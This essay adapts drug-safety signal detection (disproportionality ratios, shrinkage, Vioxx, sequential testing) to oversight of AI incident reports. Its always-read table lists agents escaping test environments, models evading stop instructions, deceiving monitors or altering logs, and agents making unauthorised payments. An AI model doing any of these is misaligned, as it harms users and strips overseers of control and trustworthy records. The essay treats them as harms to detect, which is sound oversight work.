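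*Post-marketing safety signal profile of mavacamten*, a study of a heart drug, counted 4,514,490 separate cases in the FDA's drug database for April 2022 to June 2025. That is about 1.4 million a year, or 5,500 per working day, which is more than 13 times the rate NASA's aviation analysts handled in 2023. The FDA was processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which also covered vaccines, medical devices, food, cosmetics and other products.

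The FDA has recently changed how it stores and publishes these reports. In August 2025 it began publishing drug reports daily, according to BioSpace's *FDA To Publish Drug-Related Adverse Event Reports Daily*. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is replacing the seven databases. Those databases cost about $37 million a year to run, and the agency expects to save about $120 million over five years. AEMS will also take in consumer complaints and whistleblowers' submissions, and the FDA plans to use AI to digitise reports and remove private details. The launch did not change what companies have to submit, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). Analysts can therefore see reports sooner and search them more easily, but they still have to work with whatever the reporters wrote.

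Clinical reviewers evaluate the reports, and a possible danger leads to further investigation. Reviewers typically check whether the reaction began after the patient started the drug, whether it ended when the patient stopped taking it, and whether another illness could explain it. They may also ask for a study of health records. The FDA can then change the drug's label, restrict its use, warn the public or, in rare cases, take it off the market, according to *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab*. The agency also publishes lists of the potential signals it is examining. FDA's *Potential Signals of Serious Risks/New Safety Information* states that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean that the agency has found a causal relationship.

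### Finding disproportionality in a two-by-two table

Disproportionality means that a product and a harm appear together in reports more often than their separate frequencies predict. To measure it, an analyst sorts every report in the database into one of four groups. Here is an invented database of 100,000 reports:

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 480 | 500 |
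| All other drugs | *c* = 1,000 | *d* = 98,500 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,020 | 98,980 | 100,000 |

The event makes up 4% of the drug's reports (20 of 500) but only about 1% of the reports for other drugs (1,000 of 99,500). Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 0.04 / 0.01005 = 3.98

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

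ROR = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) = (20 × 98,500) / (480 × 1,000) = 4.10

An analyst can also calculate how many reports of the event to expect if the drug and the event were unrelated. The drug accounts for 500 of the 100,000 reports, so it should account for the same fraction of the 1,020 reports of the event:

expected count *E* = 500 × 1,020 / 100,000 = 5.1

The 20 reports received are 3.9 times that number. The three measures differ slightly because they use different comparisons, but they all come from the same four counts and usually agree.

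None of them measures a patient's risk. A PRR of 3.98 means that the event makes up about four times as large a share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports. This could happen because the drug causes the event or because it causes unusually few other side effects. If the drug became safer in every other respect and *b* fell from 480 to 230, the PRR for this event would double to nearly 8, even though the same number of people had suffered it.

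Chance also affects the ratio. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the PRR, whose standard error is approximately

√[1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*)]

In the example this is 0.22, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the PRR of about 2.6 to 6.1. Most of the uncertainty comes from the term 1/*a*, because there are only 20 reports of the drug with the event. The thousand reports in the comparison group add very little to it.

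### Why small counts need shrinkage

Large databases contain a huge number of drug–event pairs with only one or two reports, and some of these pairs have very high ratios of observed to expected reports. A pair with one report and an expected count of 0.05 has a raw ratio of 20. Ranking by this ratio would put that pair far above the drug with 20 reports against an expected 5.1, although a coincidence or coding mistake could explain the single report.

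Shrinkage pulls a ratio towards 1, and pulls hardest when there is little evidence. One simple method adds 0.5 to both the number of reports, *n*, and the expected count:

(*n* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5)

The single report now scores 1.5 / 0.55 = 2.7 and the 20 reports score 20.5 / 5.6 = 3.7, so the order has reversed. Adding half a report barely changes a count of 20 but greatly increases an expected count of 0.05.

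#### The information component

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains the World Health Organization's database of side-effect reports, uses the logarithm of this shrunken ratio to base 2. It is known as the information component, or IC:

IC = log₂[(*n* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means that the database contains as many reports as expected, and each increase of 1 means twice as many. The IC is about 1.9 for the 20 reports and 1.4 for the single report. These values are fairly close, so analysts rely on IC025, the lower end of the 95% credible interval, which is the range that probably contains the true value. IC025 is about 1.2 for the 20 reports and −2.3 for the single report. The usual rule is to raise an alert when IC025 is above 0.

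Shrinkage delays alerts. If reports of the rare event keep arriving at 20 times the expected rate, two reports against 0.10 expected will not trigger an alert, but three against 0.15 will. Waiting for two more reports after the first may be acceptable for a rash. But if the reaction kills people and doctors report only one case in twenty, about 40 more patients will have suffered it before the alert.

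#### DuMouchel's empirical Bayes method

The amount of shrinkage in the IC is fixed at 0.5. The statistician William DuMouchel devised a method that estimates the amount from the database, and the FDA adopted it as its main screening algorithm. It assumes that each drug–event pair has a true ratio λ, and that the number of reports varies randomly around λ × *E*. It estimates how λ is distributed across all the pairs. If most pairs have ratios close to 1, the method shrinks an isolated high ratio more strongly toward 1.

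For a simplified version, suppose the true ratios follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, with parameters α and β. The best estimate for one pair is then

(*n* + α) / (*E* + β)

When both parameters are 0.5, this is the simple formula above. If both were instead estimated from the database as 2, the single report would score 1.5 and the 20 reports would score 3.1. DuMouchel's full method uses a mixture of two gamma distributions, so the distribution for a large group of unremarkable pairs can have a different shape from the one for a smaller group of unusual pairs. It needs five parameters, two for each distribution and one for the share of pairs in each group.

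The method's main estimate for a pair is the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). Analysts mostly use EB05, a cautious figure that has a 95% probability of being below the true ratio.

#### The usual alert thresholds

*Safety analysis of Oseltamivir and Baloxavir Marboxil after market approval* describes the UK medicines regulator's three-part rule for the PRR. One part is a minimum value of chi-squared, which measures how far the four counts differ from those expected by chance.

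| Measure | Usual rule for an alert | 20 reports, 5.1 expected | 1 report, 0.05 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-squared of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | Alert (chi-squared is 44) | No alert, too few reports |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1 and at least 3 reports | Alert (lower limit is 2.6) | No alert, too few reports |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | Alert (lower limit is 1.2) | No alert |
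| DuMouchel's method | EB05 of at least 2 | Depends on the rest of the database | Depends on the rest of the database |

These rules still produce many false alarms when a computer applies them to every pair. If 100,000 pairs had plenty of reports but no real connection, the lower limit of the ROR would exceed 1 for about 2,500 of them by chance.

Some researchers issue an alert only if a pair passes all four rules, as in *Risk of drug-related aggression in pediatric populations*. This reduces false alarms, but all four measures use the same counts. A publicity campaign or a batch of duplicate reports can push them all over their thresholds at once, so their agreement adds much less confidence than agreement among four separate studies would.

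### How well the methods work

The most informative test for an overseer measured how much earlier a computer would have found real problems and how much extra work it would have created. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) identified 405 medically important side effects that regulators had added to the official product information for 191 drugs between September 2003 and March 2007. It then applied a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) rule to the reports as they had stood at each point in that period. The rule required at least three reports and a lower 95% confidence limit above 1.

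| Result | Side effects | Share of the 405 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before regulators raised the problem by their usual methods | 217 | 53.6% |
| Flagged afterwards | 79 | 19.5% |
| Not flagged during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

The rule flagged 217 side effects early, by an average of 2.45 years. It also produced 1,561 alerts that staff would have had to assess, or 7.2 for every side effect found early. Finding a side effect that much sooner is worth a few hours' reading. However, the 2.45 years are counted from the date of the computer's alert, and reviewers might not have believed it at once. Nearly half of the side effects were first found in other ways, such as through clinical trials, published cases and doctors who noticed something odd, so the researchers recommended using the statistics alongside those methods.

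In a test reported by Singh (2016), the choice of statistical measure affected performance much less than the choice of alert threshold. The test, run by a European research consortium called PROTECT, covered 15 alert rules, built on five measures, in seven databases belonging to drug companies and regulators. PROTECT checked the alerts for 220 products against a list of known side effects. No rule combined high sensitivity (the share of known side effects it flagged) with high precision (the share of its alerts that were correct). On average across the databases, the rules had sensitivities below roughly 50% and precisions below roughly 30%.

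PROTECT therefore advised regulators to choose a measure that is easy to run and explain, then set the threshold according to how early they want alerts and how many they can investigate. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that calculating the ratios separately for different age groups and countries did help. Precision fell as products grew older, probably because the strongest side effects had already been found. An overseer should test any rule on its own database, because a rule's performance can vary greatly between databases.

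In a later test on Chinese vaccine reports from 2011 to 2015, the number of alerts depended heavily on the threshold. The loosest rule produced 602 alerts and the strictest 127. DuMouchel's method, at its stricter thresholds, found 0.9% of the common vaccine reactions used as the reference, while the most sensitive rule found 38.2%. Common reactions are a hard test for any of these methods, because a reaction such as fever is reported for nearly every vaccine and is seldom reported disproportionately often for one of them.

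Performance also depends on the type of harm. Researchers used about 5 million FDA reports to test DuMouchel's method on 136 drug–event pairs that experts had classified as real side effects and 189 that they had classified as unrelated. The probability that a real pair would score higher than an unrelated one, where 0.5 would be chance, was 0.89 for bleeding in the stomach or upper gut, 0.88 for kidney failure and 0.79 for liver injury, but only 0.70 for heart attacks. Performance on new dangers is probably lower, because doctors already knew about these side effects and may have been more likely to report them.

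The researchers used the same pairs to test a very different source of data, the internet searches of 80 million consenting users. They looked for people who searched for a drug and later for symptoms of a side effect. Searches did about as well as the FDA's reports, averaging 0.83 against 0.81, and a combination of the two averaged 0.86. An overseer with two mediocre sources may therefore gain more by combining them than by refining its statistics for one.

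#### How often reports lead to action

Lester, Neyarapally and colleagues (2013) reviewed the FDA's internal files on 371 drugs in *Evaluation of FDA safety‐related drug label changes in 2010*. Voluntary and company reports contributed to 52% of the safety-related label changes when counted by safety issue, and 55% when counted by drug. The files do not show that the reports came first in all these cases, so the share of changes that began with a report is probably smaller. They also do not show that a statistical alert prompted any investigation. The median drug had been on the market for 11 years when its label changed.

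The safety signals that the FDA publishes often lead to regulatory action. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) followed 603 signals that the FDA had identified from its drug reports between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 68.5% of them, and 78% of the resolved signals had led to regulatory action, according to Physician's Weekly (2022). Nearly all of these actions included a change to the drug's label.

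This success rate applies to signals that had already passed a review by FDA staff, so it is much higher than the success rate of raw computer alerts. Regulatory action is also an imperfect test of whether a danger was real, because adding a line to a label is easy for the FDA and officials may do it when the evidence is weak.

### What the reports leave out

The biggest gap is the number of people who took the drug without trouble. The table includes only people who had something to report, so an analyst cannot use it to calculate a rate. Twenty reports of liver failure would be alarming for a drug with 1,000 users but might be unremarkable for one with 10 million. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, an editorial on drug-safety research, cautions that a disproportionality estimate "reflects the reporting process as much as the drug itself".

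General under-reporting of a drug or an event mostly delays detection and does not distort the ratios. Suppose doctors report side effects of this drug half as often as those of other drugs, and report this event a tenth as often as other events. The expected value of *a* falls to a twentieth, *b* to a half and *c* to a tenth, so *a* × *d* and *b* × *c* both fall to a twentieth and the ROR stays at 4.10. But the expected number of reports falls from 20 to one, which is too few to trigger an alert. The ratio becomes misleading when people are especially likely, or unlikely, to report this event with this drug.

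Publicity can have that effect. If a news story about the drug and the event doubles *a* from 20 to 40 and changes nothing else, the ROR doubles to 8.2. Reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour with varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, rose by about 1,000% in the six months after an FDA warning. Most warnings seem to have much less effect. In a study of 100 drugs, reports rose after a warning for 21 of them and after a randomly chosen date for 25. An analyst should still mark the dates of warnings, lawsuits and major news stories on any chart of reports, and give more weight to an increase that came before them.

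Duplicates are common because a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same event. Three copies of one report are enough to meet the minimum of three reports in the usual screening rules. Software can match reports by the patient's age, the date and the drug, but it will miss duplicates whose details differ and may merge reports about different patients whose details match.

A well-known side effect of one drug can also hide the same side effect in another, which analysts call masking. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 reports of the event with other drugs in the earlier table concern one older drug, which has 2,000 reports in total. A new drug with eight reports of the event among its 500 reports has a PRR of 1.6, below the threshold of 2. If the analyst removes the older drug from the comparison, the event's share of reports for the remaining drugs falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the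 new drug's PRR rises to 7.8. Removing drugs that dominate the reports of an event is therefore a useful second check, although it can create false alarms.

The illness a drug treats can also cause false alarms. Patients who take diabetes drugs often have high blood sugar, and some of them report it as a side effect. A computer will then find a strong association between the drug and the disease. A clinician can usually recognise this kind of false alarm in a few minutes, which is one reason regulators don't act on the ratios alone.

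### Vioxx and the problem of common illnesses

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx, reached the US market in 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after one of its own trials found an increased risk of heart attacks and strokes. Patients who took Vioxx had 1.50 serious clotting events per 100 patient-years, meaning for every 100 people treated for a year, while patients who took a placebo had 0.78. The relative risk, *r*, was therefore about 1.9. The share of events among users that the drug caused is

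(*r* − 1) / *r*

This is about 48% for Vioxx, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack while taking it would have been right about half the time to blame the patient's age, smoking or blood pressure. Most doctors had no particular reason to suspect a painkiller, and many would not have filed a report.

A drug that raised the yearly rate of a rare skin disease from 1 in a million users to 101 in a million would cause 99% of the cases among its users, and any dermatologist who saw one would ask what the patient had been taking. Side-effect reports are much better at revealing this danger than the one from Vioxx, even though this drug would harm only 100 people per million each year and Vioxx, at the rates in the trial, would have harmed about 7,200.

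Even if doctors had reported every heart attack with every drug, a relative risk of 1.9 would have produced a PRR of about 1.9 at best, just under the usual threshold of 2. The comparison group also includes drugs for heart disease, whose users have many heart attacks, which would have lowered the ratio further. A rule based on confidence limits might have flagged Vioxx once there were enough reports, but it would also flag many harmless drugs just because their users are old or ill.

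#### The evidence the FDA already had

Better evidence came from trials and health records. In 2000 a Merck trial with about 8,000 arthritis patients found 20 heart attacks among those taking Vioxx and 4 among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. This was possible, since naproxen reduces clotting somewhat and the trial had no placebo group, but Vioxx could also have caused heart attacks. An FDA advisory committee discussed the results in February 2001, but the label did not describe them until April 2002. The FDA could not order label changes then, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck.

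The FDA's Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, also decided what to do about drugs already on sale. The Office of Drug Safety studied those drugs but could only advise. David Graham, a scientist in the safety office, and colleagues examined the records of about 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group. They found that high doses of Vioxx roughly tripled the risk of serious heart disease, although the estimate was imprecise because few patients took such doses. Graham wanted to conclude that doctors should not prescribe such high doses.

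In November 2004 Graham told a Senate committee that managers had pressed for changes to this conclusion. At the same hearing Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, defended the agency's handling of the drug. The managers' criticism may have been reasonable, since scientists often ask each other to soften claims. But the officials who judged whether Vioxx was too dangerous to sell belonged to the office that had approved it as safe enough, and the safety office had no power to act if it disagreed. Merck's own trial settled the question before the FDA reached a decision.

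The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2006 that the FDA lacked a clear and effective process for decisions about drugs already on sale, and that the safety office's role in those decisions was unclear. Along with this division of authority, Merck's resistance to stronger warnings and the ambiguity of the early evidence help explain the delay. Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require label changes and new safety studies, and told it to build a system for monitoring drugs through health records.

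### Harms for which one report is enough

Some reactions are so serious, and so often caused by drugs, that it makes no sense to wait for a statistical pattern. The EMA keeps a list of about 60 of these, called designated medical events, including acute liver failure, aplastic anaemia (in which the bone marrow stops making blood cells) and severe skin reactions. Staff review every report of one, whether or not the drug passes a statistical threshold. This is an always-read list, a list of harms so serious that an overseer examines even a single report, whatever the statistics show.

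Experience with skin reactions supports this approach. In Stevens–Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis, large areas of skin blister and peel away, and many patients die. The FDA found that individual case reports were the main source of evidence when it added these reactions to drug labels after approval. A few well-documented cases can be enough for regulatory action because the diseases are very rare in people who have not taken a suspect drug. According to the EMA, PROTECT also recommended systematically using a list of serious events.

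A list has to be short to be useful. If 0.1% of the FDA's drug reports named a listed event, staff would have about 1,400 to read each year. Adding events until 10% of reports qualified would raise that to 140,000, and a report of liver failure would again wait in a long queue. Common illnesses, even deadly ones, do not belong on the list. Heart attacks are not among the EMA's designated events, so the list would not have revealed the danger of Vioxx.

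Screening against a list can also miss reports that were coded badly. If a patient writes "my skin is coming off" and somebody codes it as a rash, a computer search for the listed codes will not find the report. Overseers can reduce this risk by searching the original text as well as the codes, and by adding a few milder terms that people often use for the same event. They also need a way to add new entries quickly, since nobody can list a kind of harm that has never occurred.

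### Sequential testing in the FDA's Sentinel system

Health records fill the largest gap in side-effect reports by including people who took a drug and stayed well. The FDA's Sentinel system uses the records of insurers and healthcare organisations, which keep the data themselves and convert them to a common format. When the FDA has a question, each organisation runs the same program on its own records and returns a summary. Analysts can compare, for instance, the rate of heart attacks among new users of two painkillers without waiting for a doctor to suspect a connection.

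New records arrive all the time, so analysts want to check a new drug repeatedly, but repeating an ordinary statistical test increases the chance of a false alarm. If a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and analysts repeat it as data accumulate, the chance of at least one rises to about 14% after five checks and 25% after twenty.

Sequential tests set a higher threshold to allow for the repeated checks. In a common version, analysts compare the number of cases so far, *n*, with the number they would expect if the drug were harmless, *E*. Whenever *n* is larger, they calculate

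*n* × ln(*n* / *E*) − (*n* − *E*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. They raise an alarm if the result goes above a limit fixed in advance. If they plan to continue until they would expect 20 cases, a limit of about 3.6 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, however often they look. When the expected number is 5, a single ordinary test would raise an alarm at 10 cases, while the sequential test waits for 13. In exchange for those three cases, analysts can check every week and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

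This method could in principle have found the problem with Vioxx quickly. At the rates in Merck's final trial, the sequential test would typically raise an alarm after about 21 events where 11 were expected. That would take roughly 1,400 patient-years, or 17,000 people taking the drug for a month. The calculation assumes the extra risk begins at once, which Merck disputed, and that analysts know the normal rate exactly. In real records, patients who receive a new drug are often sicker than those who receive an old one, or have already tried other treatments without success. Analysts try to match similar patients, but they cannot match on unrecorded facts, such as how much each patient smokes.

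Researchers have used sequential testing, which repeats a check as data accumulate, to follow new users of the diabetes drug saxagliptin in Sentinel, and found no increase in heart attacks. Such a result is useful because side-effect reports can almost never show that a suspected danger is absent or small. Sequential testing is one of many options. Arnaud (2017), in *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare*, counted 15 methods for searching health records. Coste (2022), in *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, reviewed a larger literature and found that no method was best for all drugs and outcomes.

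Health records have not replaced reports. Insurers' data arrive months late and omit reactions for which nobody sought treatment. Analysts running a sequential test must also choose the drug and the harm beforehand, and they often get the idea from a report. Dhodapkar and colleagues looked for Sentinel studies of 76 signals that the FDA first published in 2014 and 2015 and later resolved. They found relevant studies for only four, so the FDA had to decide on most of the signals without Sentinel's help. None of these studies supported the action the agency took, though Sentinel was still new when the signals appeared, and a study that fails to confirm a danger does not prove the drug safe.

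## Sorting and counting AI reports with software

Drug regulators can count side effects because every report names a drug and a coder has matched the reaction to a standard dictionary. An AI report may name only an app, describe the harm in the writer's own words, and concern an event that several other people have reported. Before it can count anything, an overseer therefore needs staff or software to extract the facts, assign a category of harm, merge reports of the same event, and link separate events that involve the same model or cause.

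Suppose a traveller complains that a holiday app emptied her bank account. Her bank reports 14 payments she never approved, and the app's owner reports a fault in its booking agent. These are three reports of one event, so the overseer should merge them. A month later, a shopping app built on the same model makes payments without permission. The overseer should link the two events without merging them, because merging would hide that the fault had recurred. It should also keep every original report, so that staff can undo a bad merge.

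Duplicate reports have become harder to interpret since people began writing reports with AI. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes very detailed duplicates sent to curl, a widely used free data-transfer program whose lead developer is Stenberg. Ten people who run the same AI tool on the same code may send ten long, differently worded reports of one flaw. These reports look like independent confirmation but are closer to a single observation.

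AI has no equivalent of the medical dictionary. The AI Incident Database hosts several sets of categories because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI techniques from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An overseer can reduce this problem by classifying reports by what the system did and whom it harmed, since these change more slowly than the technology, and by using software to reclassify old reports whenever the categories change.

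### How accurate the software is

The AI Incident Database has published one of the few checks on software that classifies AI reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sends each incident to a language model twice. The first request produces a summary, a list of harms and a set of risk categories. The second rates the severity of each harm from the structured facts alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision, which helps people trace errors.

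Spot checks suggested that the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. A few differed by much more, sometimes because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. Mylius calls the check preliminary and gives no sample size, and newer models may do better. A rating that differs from one person's is not necessarily wrong, since the specialists who scored software flaws for the US inspectors often disagreed with each other.

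Results from other reporting systems suggest that software is better at noticing a problem than at judging how serious it is. In 2026, an AI scanner produced 45 findings about curl, and the developers confirmed five of them as security vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and the change recommended in the last one would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent.

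Amazon had a much higher error rate when it scanned AI training data for child sexual abuse material in 2025. Its software detected 1,098,047 possible items, which the company reported to the CyberTipline, the US reporting system for online child exploitation. Amazon disclosed that human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376, so 99.6% were false positives. The company said it had chosen a "deliberately cautious approach", according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. That may be sensible when deciding what to remove from training data, but it gave investigators about a million false reports to deal with.

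These figures come from very different tasks, so an overseer cannot use them to predict how well its own software will perform. The overseer should have two people label a few hundred of its reports without seeing the software's labels, then compare their labels with the software's for each category. For rare harms, the most important figure is how often the software applies the label to reports that do not describe that harm.

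### Disproportionality with three AI models

Here is an invented database of 5,000 reports, after staff have sorted them correctly:

| | Unauthorised actions | Harmful medical advice | Leaked private data | Fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36 | 1,200 | 564 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Model B | 60 | 500 | 440 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Model C | 24 | 40 | 36 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 120 | 1,740 | 1,040 | 2,100 | 5,000 |

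Model C deserves attention first, although Model B has the most reports of unauthorised actions. Unauthorised actions make up 12% of the reports about Model C and 2% of those about the other two models, so Model C's proportional reporting ratio is 6. Model B's ratio is 1.8, and no other pair of model and report type in the table reaches the usual threshold of 2.

Model C may have more reports of unauthorized actions than Model A because companies use Model C mainly to run agents and Model A mainly to answer questions, which would give Model C many more opportunities to act without permission. An analyst should compare Model C with other models that run agents before drawing any conclusion.

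Classification errors can hide the pattern. Suppose software recognises 90% of unauthorised actions but also gives that label to 5% of the other reports. Model C then appears to have about 30 cases and the other models about 322, and the ratio falls from 6 to 2.3. The ratio falls because of the false labels, since other reports outnumber real unauthorised actions by about 40 to one. If the software mislabels only 1% of the other reports, the ratio is 4.2. The missed cases don't affect the ratio, just as general under-reporting of side effects doesn't.

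Unmerged duplicates can create a false pattern. If 20 of Model C's 24 reports describe the same event, the model accounts for only five of the 181 separate events, and its true ratio is 1.4.

### Missing data and how to supply it

A medicine usually keeps the same formula for years, but a developer can replace a model within weeks and change its instructions or tools overnight. Suppose 20 of Model C's 24 cases involve a new version, which accounts for only 40 of the model's 200 reports. The ratio for that version alone is about 25, so combining all versions hides most of the problem. But separating them leaves fewer reports to analyse for each version, and the developer may withdraw a version before three reports of the same harm arrive. Overseers need the exact version in each report and a dated list of changes from each developer. Analysts can then examine a version alone and together with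 closely related versions.

Developers also keep detailed usage figures private, so an analyst can't tell whether 24 cases came from a thousand tasks or a billion. They could give overseers confidential monthly figures for each version, including the number of conversations and the hours that agents spent with access to outside systems. The number of users would be a poor substitute, because one customer may run thousands of agents.

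The same model failure can occur in many products whose names do not mention the model. If 12 apps built on Model C each have two reports of the failure, and reporters name only the app, no app will meet the usual minimum of three reports. A register of the model versions used in each product would let software count all 24 reports together. Developers already know which companies pay for access to their models, but those companies would have to disclose what they built.

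Press coverage can bring in hundreds of complaints about old events in a week. A form can help overseers identify them by asking when the event happened and what prompted the person to report it. Overseers could better measure how often failures occur by examining a random sample of a developer's logs, because news stories don't affect past failure rates.

A single company can distort the count even more than the press can. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, counted 67,000 reports related to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's scan produced 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and these contained nothing that investigators could act on, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*. Without Amazon's reports, the total grew about sixfold, compared with 22-fold in the published figures.

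The reporting form made the confusion worse because it had one checkbox for generative AI. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, explained that this made a report of an old image in training data look the same as a report of a newly generated one. According to Techdirt, nearly 80% of the reports with that label in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse material, yet The New York Times initially presented the whole total as AI-generated. An AI overseer should use separate boxes for what a system produced, what it did and what someone found in its training data. It should also publish its totals with and without the largest reporter.

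### Tracking harms in phases

Public health agencies often have to act on late and incomplete case counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they sorted outbreaks into broad phases and matched their response to each one. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose doing the same for types of AI harm, with six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
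2. Rare occurrence: isolated incidents happen at a low rate.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents increase faster than use of the technology.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate is high and steady, and nobody has managed to reduce it.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but they are less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: safeguards keep incidents infrequent and mild.

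To choose a phase, analysts correct the counts for reporting delays, divide them by a measure of use, and adjust for media attention. They then look for lasting changes in the adjusted rate.

Abraham and colleagues tested this on self-driving cars, for which California has unusually good data. Companies that test the cars there must report every collision within ten days and disclose their mileage every year. The researchers compared the official collision counts with the AI Incident Database, which relies on the press. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. When the researchers assigned a phase to each month from each source, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore

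(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The database recorded no incident in 46 of the 85 months, although the official data show at least one collision every month. (The dates in the paper cover only 74 months, so either the dates or the number of months must be wrong.) This test is harsh, because newspapers have no reason to cover a scraped bumper, but it still shows that press reports are a poor basis for choosing a phase.

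The researchers propose having experts interpret the data. They illustrated this by using incident reports to identify Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion there and Cruise's withdrawal. But they already knew the industry's history. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in mileage. Experts who start with that assumption are unlikely to notice when a new version is more dangerous, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

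Their second case, deepfakes, has no official count for comparison. The researchers estimated use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found a lasting increase in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The finding held when they changed their model's settings, but that doesn't show that popularity on GitHub is a good measure of use. Under the six-phase rules, the latest period counts as "endemic and mitigated". The researchers preferred "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. They may be right, but the two labels would lead a government to very different policies.

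Phases could help a government decide which common harms need new rules, if it has mandatory reports and usage figures. They are much less useful for deciding which new reports to open.

### An always-read list for AI

Counting reports cannot detect a first catastrophic failure, because the usual statistical rules would not raise an alert for a single report, and under the phase system it would count as a "rare occurrence". AI overseers, like drug regulators, therefore need a list of the types of report that a person always reads.

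A type of report belongs on the list if the potential harm is extreme or irreversible, innocent explanations are uncommon, and a reader can recognise it from a short account. These seem the best candidates:

| Report | Why one is enough |
|---|---|
| An agent escaped from a test environment or entered a system without permission | It may be able to do the same elsewhere within hours, and an escape in May preceded the attack on Hugging Face |
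| A model evaded an instruction to stop | Most emergency measures depend on being able to stop it |
| A model deceived its monitors or altered its logs | Its later failures may leave no evidence to count |
| Someone stole a frontier model's weights | Nobody can recall the copies |
| A model gave usable help with a weapon of mass destruction | The first attack could kill thousands |
| An AI system made a dangerous change to a power, water or transport network | The harm could reach many people before an investigation begins |
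| Someone died, and a transcript shows a model encouraging or instructing them | The transcript is direct evidence of what the model contributed |

The entry for deaths is narrow because some chatbot users would have died by suicide anyway. A report with no detail beyond the person's use of a chatbot is as hard to interpret as a report of one heart attack in a patient taking Vioxx. But a transcript can show what the chatbot told the person, and a drug report has nothing comparable. Ordinary fraud and wrong answers should stay off the list because they are common enough to analyze statistically.

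If 2% of 10,000 annual reports matched the list, staff would have about four a week to read. A match should guarantee a prompt human reading but not a full investigation, since reporters will learn which words attract attention. When curl paid rewards for security flaws, people labeled every report critical in the hope of a large payment, Stenberg told LWN, a news site about free software. Cases that still seem serious after the first reading could go to the kind of in-depth investigation that METR has proposed for misbehaving agents, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

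### Floods of poor or machine-written reports

AI has made reports very easy to write, but people still need time to check them. During 2025, worthless AI-written reports overwhelmed curl's reward programme. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. Three or four said they had, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and at the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports.

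By April the junk reports had stopped, but the workload had grown because reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all showed signs of AI assistance, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, a rate at least as good as in 2024, before the flood. Ending the rewards probably drove away people who wanted easy money. However, people from more than 20 other software projects told Stenberg they were seeing similar trends, so better AI tools probably explain part of the improvement.

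People kept sending serious reports without the rewards. In the autumn, curl prepared fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, including one it rated high severity (Stenberg, 2026). It had published only two others with that rating since 2021.

The maintainers were so overworked by then that they had refused all vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, said the break had almost no downsides for the people involved, though he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. The feared surge in reports did not come. Seven arrived in the first week of August, and the team confirmed one as a new low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. An AI regulator could not safely do the same. If it had stopped taking reports in July 2026, it would have been closed during the attack on Hugging Face. When too many reports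 arrive, it could pause its least urgent channel and keep the others open.

#### The CyberTipline

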